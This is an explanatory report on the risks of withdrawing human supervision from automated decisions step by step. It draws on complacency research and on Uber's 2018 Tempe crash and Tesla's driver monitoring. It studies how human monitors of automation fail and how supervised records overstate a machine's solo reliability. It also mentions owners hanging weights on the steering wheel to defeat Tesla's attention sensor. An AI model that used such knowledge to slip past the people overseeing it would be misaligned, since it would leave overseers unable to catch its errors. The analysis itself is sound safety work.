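# Risks of gradually removing human oversight from automated decisions, with automated vehicles as the main case

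## What human supervision catches, and what reducing it costs

Human oversight is a person's power to notice an automated decision and to stop, correct or undo it. For example, when a customer pays by card, the bank's software estimates from the amount, the place and the customer's habits whether a thief is using the card, then allows or blocks the payment. Sometimes it wrongly allows a theft or blocks a traveller's hotel payment. The bank can have people oversee the software, but as the software improves, the bank has reasons to remove them, because they cost money, slow payments down and are not always attentive. Staged removal means withdrawing human oversight in steps, each meant to be based on experience from the previous one. Makers of automated cars and trucks have done this on public roads, where an error can kill someone and nobody can undo it.

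Oversight of the bank's software could take five forms, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Approving each decision. An employee looks at every payment that the software proposes to block, and nothing happens until the employee agrees.
2. Watching and intervening. The software acts by itself while an employee follows the payments on a screen and steps in when one looks wrong.
3. Answering when asked. The software acts alone unless its own estimate is doubtful, and sends only the doubtful payments to an employee.
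4. Checking a sample afterwards. An employee reviews, say, one payment in a thousand from the week before, too late for those customers but in time to correct the software.
5. Being able to halt the whole system. Nobody looks at single payments, but a manager can switch the software off.

The forms of supervision are ordered by how early a person can act and on how many decisions. The largest loss comes when a person stops watching the system and only responds to its requests for help, because the software then has to detect problems itself. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision about a payment, it won't request help, and no employee will be told about the error.

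Much of the literature divides human oversight into three positions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves every decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. None of these positions clearly covers a person the system calls when it is stuck. Driverless taxi services depend on such people, so the finer division is worth keeping.

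According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), any form of human oversight requires a person who understands enough to recognise that action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. People who have the responsibility without that control provide only an illusion of oversight. Even someone with the right to approve every decision may lack the necessary understanding. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them because participants anchored on the number.

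### Levels of driving automation

The common vocabulary for vehicle automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, the vehicle engineers' association, usually called J3016. It sorts automation features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works everywhere or only in certain conditions.

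At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while a human must watch throughout, respond to whatever the system does not handle and correct its mistakes. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task and handles its own failures, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene", but only within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which its maker allows it to run by itself. Level 5 removes those limits. Below, driverless operation means a Level 4 system driving with no human ready to take over at once.

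These levels describe the role that the design gives to the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A Level 2 car with an inattentive driver is therefore classed as supervised, although nobody is supervising it. A car can also have more supervision than its level implies. A company testing a car designed for Level 4 usually puts a safety driver inside, who is paid to watch the automation and take over. Until that person leaves, the car runs under the same form of oversight as a Level 2 car.

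After the safety driver leaves, staff elsewhere may still help through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, they respond to the vehicle's queries or suggest a path, but don't steer. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. In remote driving, staff steer, accelerate and brake the vehicle.

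### When supervision pays

A supervisor is worth having when the harm that the supervisor prevents is greater than the cost of the supervision plus whatever harm the supervisor does. For each decision:

*error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of supervision + harm from wrong interventions*

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the human supervisor notices and corrects in time. A wrong intervention is one that overrides a correct decision, as when an employee blocks an honest customer, or a driver brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind rear-ends them.

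In an invented example, a system makes a million decisions with an error rate of 1%, and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so 2,000 of the 10,000 errors escape. The system then improves, and its error rate falls to 0.1%. The supervisor, who now sees errors a tenth as often, checks less well and catches 40% of them. Supervision costs $5 per decision throughout, and for simplicity the supervisor never intervenes wrongly.

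| Arrangement (invented figures) | Errors made | Errors escaping | Cost of supervision | Total cost at $10,000 per error | Total cost at $100,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, supervised | 10,000 | 2,000 | $5 million | $25 million | $205 million |
| Improved system, supervised | 1,000 | 600 | $5 million | $11 million | $65 million |
| Improved system, alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | $10 million | $100 million |

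Running the improved system without a supervisor is safer than running the old system with one, but less safe than running the improved system with one. A company could truthfully announce that its unsupervised system lets through half as many errors as its supervised system used to, even though removing the supervisor raises the number of errors that get through by two thirds.

Whether to remove the supervisor depends on how much harm each error does. The supervisor of the improved system catches 400 errors for $5 million, or $12,500 per error. If an error does $10,000 of harm, removing the supervisor is worthwhile. If it does $100,000, the supervisor prevents $40 million of harm and should stay. Before the improvement, catching an error cost only $625. That cost has risen twentyfold, although the machine's error rate fell only tenfold, because the supervisor now catches half as large a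 share of the errors.

Wrong interventions would further strengthen the case for removing the supervisor. If the supervisor also wrongly overrode 100 correct decisions in the million, each time doing as much harm as an error, the break-even harm would rise from $12,500 to about $16,700. A company may also remove a supervisor who is worth keeping if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an error does $100,000 of harm, but nine tenths of it falls on strangers who are never compensated. The company bears only $10,000 of that harm, which is below the break-even level, so it removes the supervisor even though the total harm prevented is greater than the supervisor's cost.

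Some writers assign oversight by stakes alone. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes giving AI systems full authority over low-risk routine work such as data input, requiring supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and leaving the final decision to a human in high-risk operations such as robotic surgery. Harm is also part of the formula, but high stakes do not make a supervisor useful if the catch rate is close to zero. The value of supervision therefore depends heavily on how the catch rate changes as a system improves.

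### Why the catch rate falls

Part of the fall is sensible, because looking for errors takes time and the same time finds fewer of them as they grow rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person checking drafts written by an AI model. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A worker who wants to minimise total minutes, including those somebody will lose later to missed errors, should check only while the error rate is above κ/(C − R), where C is the number of minutes a missed error takes up later and R is the number needed to repair it at once. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it 10 and dealing with it later 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

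Above that threshold, the ideal checker lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, however many drafts are wrong to begin with. So as the drafts improve, the share of errors it catches falls even though the checker is no more careless, from about 92% when one draft in ten is wrong to 58% when one in fifty is wrong, and to none when the error rate is below the threshold.

Trusting the drafts too much reduces checking further and wastes time overall. In the same example, with an error rate well above the threshold, a worker who believes the drafts are ten times more reliable than they are saves about 12 minutes of visible time on each but loses 33.5 minutes overall once later repairs are counted. A worker who trusts the drafts ten times too little loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, so the result does not carry over directly to people. When told the error rate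 was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Psychologists call the human version automation complacency, in which a person checks a system less as it proves reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for the trait, reports that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. That standard is hard to set. Lijo's model offers one for a reader who can decide how long to spend on a page, but a driver can't decide how long to spend on a hazard, because the car's speed limits the time available.

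The classic account is older than any of these systems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by a British psychologist about process plants and flight decks, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remainder, which is to monitor the machine and to take over when it fails. Both jobs suffer from the automation itself. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner, at the very moment when conditions are abnormal and call for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas an operator called to an emergency has to act on very little. (How long drivers need to take back control bears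 on the later account of Waymo.)

Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms help, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Where a company installed the machine because it decides better and faster than people, Bainbridge called checking its decisions "an impossible task", because the person has no better standard to check them against.

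The paper draws on other people's studies and on plant experience. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported a direct test in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures substantially less well than those whose routine alternated.

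*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes in detail an experiment with the same design. Twenty-four adults watched four gauges on which 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. An automated routine caught 14 of the 16 at high reliability, leaving 2 to the person, and 9 at low reliability, leaving 7. The experimenters told everyone that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also to concentrate on steering and fuel. Detection rates in the constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but did in each of the remaining eleven. The alternating-reliability group passed 80% detection after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20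 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

In that report, whether the routine caught 56% or 88% of malfunctions made no significant difference; what mattered was that its reliability stayed constant. So the experiment does not itself show that people check less as a machine gets better, although it is usually described that way. With only six people at each constant level, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and both levels are far below the reliability at which a company would consider removing the supervisor. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites other research that did find the effect. People in that research detected more failures when reliability was lower, although even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand.

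Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one and people shift their attention to the work that seems to need it. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The related automation bias, in which people follow a faulty aid or fail to act because it gave no warning, also appears in teams, and training or instructions do not prevent it. Adding a second person or giving a stricter briefing may therefore not be enough to repair supervision, an issue that returns with Uber's test cars in Arizona.

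On the attention account, a supervisor with nothing else to do should perform well. This may still be compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring, because the laboratory sessions lasted only thirty minutes and each contained several failures. A safety driver may go weeks without a failure, and will usually find a competing task, such as a phone. The state of mind behind the lapses is less certain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a French experiment, set out to show that more reliable automation makes the mind wander more, but found that mind wandering was independent of reliability. The experiment had only sixteen participants, so the result is a reason for caution about the mechanism more than a refutation.

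People miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare, even when there is no automation to trust. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance and had no other task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Larger panels deciding by majority vote missed even more, because a majority vote improves on a single judgment only if each voter is right more often than not, and these students were wrong slightly more than half the time on cancerous cells. Reviewers who share the same experience of a reliable system may likewise miss the same failures.

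The same paper contains a possible remedy. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the working images but raised their share to 50% in the practice images, on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised somewhat more false alarms. Planted errors might keep a supervisor of automation alert in a similar way. Bainbridge had considered artificially raising the rate of computer failures but thought it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the machine. The two positions are compatible if the planted errors come in training or in clearly separate tests.

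Better displays are a less certain remedy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. With the existing display, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Becoming more confident without becoming more accurate is close to the over-trust in Lijo's model.

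The evidence supports the direction of the fall in the invented example but gives little indication of its size. None of the experiments here justifies the drop from 80% to 40%, or any other figure for a driver, a clerk or a doctor, so an organisation that wants to know its supervisors' catch rate has to measure it.

### What can go wrong step by step

An organisation that withdraws supervision in stages judges each stage by the results of the one before. Those results were recorded while a human was watching, so they measure the human and the machine together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI system catches 60%. If their misses are independent, only 8% of hazards get past both (20% of 40%). The paper uses these figures to argue that a mediocre machine can still be valuable as a second check. They also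 show the risk of removing the person, since the machine alone would miss 40% of hazards, and an organisation could not work that out from the 8% figure alone.

In general, a machine's own rate of harmful errors is the rate recorded under supervision divided by the fraction of harmful errors that the supervisor misses. The supervised record therefore becomes more misleading as the supervisor catches more errors. It makes the machine look five times better than it is when the supervisor catches 80% of them, and a hundred times better at 99%.

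Counting the supervisor's interventions as well as the failures gives a better but still imperfect estimate of how the system would perform alone. Some interventions were unnecessary, so the count overstates the machine's errors, but it also omits errors that the supervisor overlooked and that happened to do no harm. Companies therefore use counterfactual simulation, replaying moments when a human took over to estimate what the system would have done. These estimates are only as good as the simulation of other road users. The record also depends on the supervisors' skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a record built by experienced safety drivers is a less reliable guide to the next stage if less experienced people will supervise it.

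Comparing each reduction in supervision only with the last can also hide a large total increase in errors. Suppose, in another invented example, that an organisation loosens supervision five times and each time 20% more errors escape than before. Escaped errors would rise from 600 to almost 1,500 per million decisions, even if no single increase looked alarming. A single increase might even go undetected. In a trial of 100,000 decisions, the first step would raise the expected number of escaped errors from 60 to 72, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

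Most of the pressure on human approval steps is to remove them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, describes how the human's role drifts from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. The paper gives two causes, complacency and machine speed. When a program repairs a security flaw in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck, and somebody will remove it. Neither cause involves evidence that the machine can be trusted alone.

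The remaining danger is that unnoticed errors go unrecorded. In the worked example, the supervisor of the old system logged 8,000 errors and the supervisor of the improved one logged 400. The log shows a twentyfold improvement, but the machine improved only tenfold. The extra factor of two comes from the supervisor's declining attention, yet it looks like a reason to reduce supervision further. Once the supervisor is removed, the log contains only errors that are obvious without one, such as crashes. A wrong accusation may not be obvious. When Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud without a caseworker, the people best placed to notice the mistakes were the accused. Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Bainbridge describes a controller that keeps compensating for a failing component, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

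Sampling can restore some of the visibility lost when human oversight is reduced. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that takes routine work away from overloaded security staff. The system must record every case it handles alone, so that a reviewer can later examine the decision not to show it to a human. It must also regularly send people a sample of cases that they are required to review, which keeps them in practice and helps them trust the system neither too much nor too little. The proposal is untested, but its logic is sound if the sample is random and the reviewers do not know what the machine concluded. Otherwise, the share of errors that reviewers catch would also be unknown.

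### The case for small steps

There is still a good argument for removing supervision, though not all at once. A supervised record cannot settle how a machine performs alone, so somebody must at some point let it work alone and observe the results. The safest way to do this is to start with a few vehicles on quiet streets, in good weather and at low speeds. If the machine turns out worse than the record suggested, few people suffer and the supervisors can return the next day. Waiting for certainty also leads to deaths wherever the machine is already better than the people it would replace. And a supervisor kept in place for reassurance may catch little, intervene wrongly and take the blame for failures that no human could have prevented. Bainbridge concluded that when failures unfold within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable by itself, and that if it cannot be, and the consequences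 of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

The argument depends on each step being reversible. A bank that has moved its fraud staff to other work cannot recall them in a day, and their skills will have faded by the time they return. The staff also did more than catch errors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, objects that human factors research treats variability in human performance as a liability to suppress, although few of its own solutions would work if people didn't adapt to what the designers did not foresee. Nobody records that adaptation, so estimates of what removing people will cost leave out its loss. An organisation can reverse a step only while it keeps paying for the means to do so, which reduces the saving.

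The argument also depends on a small trial being able to reveal the danger, and for rare, severe harm it usually cannot. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that n independent trials pass without a failure. The largest p that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence follows in two lines:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n

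Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million clean trials. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%, so a worker would need to audit 352 drafts in a row on the same kind of task without finding an error before stopping the checks.

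The rule also shows how quickly an organisation may expand. After n clean trials, the next n could still bring three failures on average, so even a doubling carries a real chance of the first serious accident, and a tenfold expansion could bring thirty failures. If a human was watching during the trials, the bound applies to the human and the machine together. If the human catches 80% of failures, the bound for the machine alone is 15/n, five times higher. If nobody has measured the catch rate, there is no bound for the machine alone. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and test the same system. A thousand trips along one street in dry weather are in some respects closer to one trial than to a thousand, and trials run before a substantial software change tested a different system.

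## Uber's test cars in Arizona: from two operators to one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone behind the wheel. Uber had stopped assigning a second employee to ride with the driver the previous autumn.

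The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact and examines the company decisions that had left so much to Vasquez.

### Why Uber removed the second operator

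Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, called its safety drivers operators and at first put two in each car. The operator in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and tagged unusual events for the engineers. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, this "co-pilot" also called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in touch with the base.

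In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two operators' jobs into one. It had installed a tablet on which an operator could tag an event with one or two touches, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs. It also said the change allowed it to run more test cars. At the time of the crash, its Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, so halving the crews freed many operators. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in the car.

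Neither of Uber's reasons was evidence that one person could supervise the car as well as two. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suspected that Uber dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well". He called this complacency too, in a statement attached to the NTSB report. The investigators recorded only the tablet and the larger fleet as reasons.

The remaining operator had to monitor the road and the automation, keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, intervene in emergencies, and tag events, which meant looking away from the road. Uber had encouraged its operators to report colleagues who broke the safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to see a violation. Ian Bennett, a former operator in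 Pittsburgh, said in a press article kept by the AI Incident Database that without a second person "it was easy to get complacent", especially as the car improved.

A co-pilot might not have seen Herzberg either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that teams, like individuals, follow faulty automation, and Uber's co-pilots spent part of each trip looking at a laptop. But an operator would find it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

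### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The timings below come from the car's data and cameras, as the NTSB reported them.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards the centre console |
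| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
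| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continued | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Delay ended; sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
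| 0.02 | Automation disengaged | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so neither prediction put her in the car's path until the car had almost reached her.

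Uber had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied largely on the operators to handle it.

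This limits what the 50,000 earlier trips could prove, because operators supervised them. Even for the car and its operator together, by the rule of three, 50,000 trips without a death are consistent with a rate as high as about one death per 17,000 trips.

When the system finally recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the system gave no audible warning that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact.

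The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition of the danger and the weak braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9, and let the braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds (7/5) to reach the full permitted braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once under these limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

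The car, a modified Volvo XC90, also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake, both able to respond to pedestrians. Both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 of them without driver input, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

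Vasquez could have seen Herzberg too. Nothing blocked the view, the streetlights lit the crossing, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Vasquez had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, although some of these glances were too short to affect safety. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes.

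### Safeguards that depended on one person

Uber had a separate explanation for each safeguard it removed or weakened. The tablet had made tagging easier, the radars interfered with each other, and false alarms could cause dangerous braking. Each change might be acceptable if an alert person sat behind the wheel. But they all relied on the same person, so a single lapse of attention left Herzberg without the protection Uber was counting on. The system's alert also came too late to help that person, sounding a fifth of a second before impact.

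A camera in each car faced the operator, so Uber could have found out how attentive its operators were. According to the NTSB, supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it could not have calculated how common phone use was, let alone its operators' catch rate.

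The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, after she began working alone. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether an operator is watching the road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its road testing, and its head of operations filled the manager's role without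 experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept a person in the car, and when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

In *Death By Uber 4*, human factors specialist Marc Green objects to this ranking. Green argues that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful laps, so it makes no sense to name Vasquez as the cause and Uber as merely a contributor. In an earlier part of the series, Green says that Uber cut the number of operators despite warnings from some employees. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Green's view than the formal wording suggests. In remarks printed by the trade magazine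 ISHN, Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB leaves fault and liability to the courts. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday (2023) reported that the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, after which the conviction could become a misdemeanour.

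At the hearing, a prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The person in the driver's seat had only that job until Uber merged the two operators' roles, but since October 2017 Vasquez had also been responsible for tagging. The extra task does not excuse her, because she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes of the trip.

Her lawyers gave a different account, in which a television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee. If so, she was looking at something related to her job. But the NTSB had video of her placing a phone in the centre console before the drive, and it concluded that her personal phone was the distraction. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the two accounts. Her lawyer also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had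 sent her out without a second employee, and said that a crash was "not a question of if but when".

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern that this outcome may fit. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects a system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though that operator had limited control over it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which operators made worse by shutting off cooling pumps. Their instruments had misled them about the water level, and managers had neglected a known fault, yet the headlines blamed human error.

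Operators do not always take the blame for accidents with automated machines. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the harm had come to light slowly, so months of inquiry had already identified a software error by the time the press reported it. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges, two months before the NTSB's preliminary report on the software failures.

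Vasquez fits the definition less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to control the plant but had the wrong information. She had a clear view, a working brake and training in exactly this hazard. Uber was paying her to watch, and she was not allowed to use a phone. Most people would say that she did something wrong, and those who blame her for it are right that she had control.

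Green's argument that inattention is inevitable does not fully answer this. An operator can lose vigilance while watching the road, but one who starts a television show breaks a rule she could have kept. Still, Vasquez's lapse matches the laboratory studies of complacency, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of it. An employer with 254 operators can expect some of them to look away, even if it cannot tell which. This does not excuse those operators, but it obliges the employer to plan for them. Only Uber could decide how many people sat in each car, whether anyone checked the cameras and whether the Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on.

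The term "moral crumple zone" therefore describes who was punished better than who was at fault. Vasquez was partly to blame, but she was the only one to face criminal charges for a crash to which Uber's decisions had contributed. The NTSB did criticise Uber severely, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and Uber closed its Tempe centre two months after the crash, so the operators lost their jobs.

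### What Uber restored

After the crash, Uber stopped all testing on public roads. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and now kept the Volvo's collision warning and emergency brake on. Uber had switched them off because they were incompatible with its own system. It fixed this within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

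It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the system to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase at the new, lower speed. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards, because Uber had corrected the faults that this crash exposed.

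Every car again carried two people, whom Uber now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat no longer had to tag events and could sit there for at most four hours per shift, with a break after two. The one in the passenger seat tagged events and helped watch the road. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video.

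## Tesla: from drivers who must watch to cars with nobody inside

Uber paid and trained the people who watched its cars, and after the crash it used a camera to check that they were watching. Tesla gave much the same job to its customers, but it does not choose them, pay them or limit their hours. Its Autopilot system keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, responds to traffic lights and follows a route through a city. Both are partial automation, so the owner must watch throughout and correct mistakes.

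Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a taxi service in Austin, Texas, on a version of the same software. Tesla employees rode in the cars at first, later in only some of them, and by August 2026 apparently in none.

### How the car checks that its owner is watching

For years Tesla relied mainly on a sensor in the steering wheel to check that drivers were paying attention. The sensor measures the small twisting force, or torque, a resting hand applies. If it detects none for a while, the car displays a message, then flashes and beeps, and eventually slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. But the sensor detects only that something is pulling on the wheel, so some owners hung weights on it, and a driver with one hand on the wheel can hold a phone in the other. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, in which the driver was probably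 distracted by a phone game, the NTSB concluded that torque was a poor way to tell whether a driver was engaged. In 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the mirror to watch the driver's face as well.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. In about half, it found too little data or another explanation. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. Among the crashes where NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible, the driver had at least five seconds to react in 59, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. The NTSB estimated that Vasquez would have had two to four seconds.

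NHTSA concluded that Autopilot let drivers use it very widely while requiring little attention from them. That is consistent with laboratory research on complacency, but the agency's sample consists of crashes, which are the errors that drivers failed to correct. The sample doesn't show how many errors drivers did correct, so it can't be used to calculate the share they caught.

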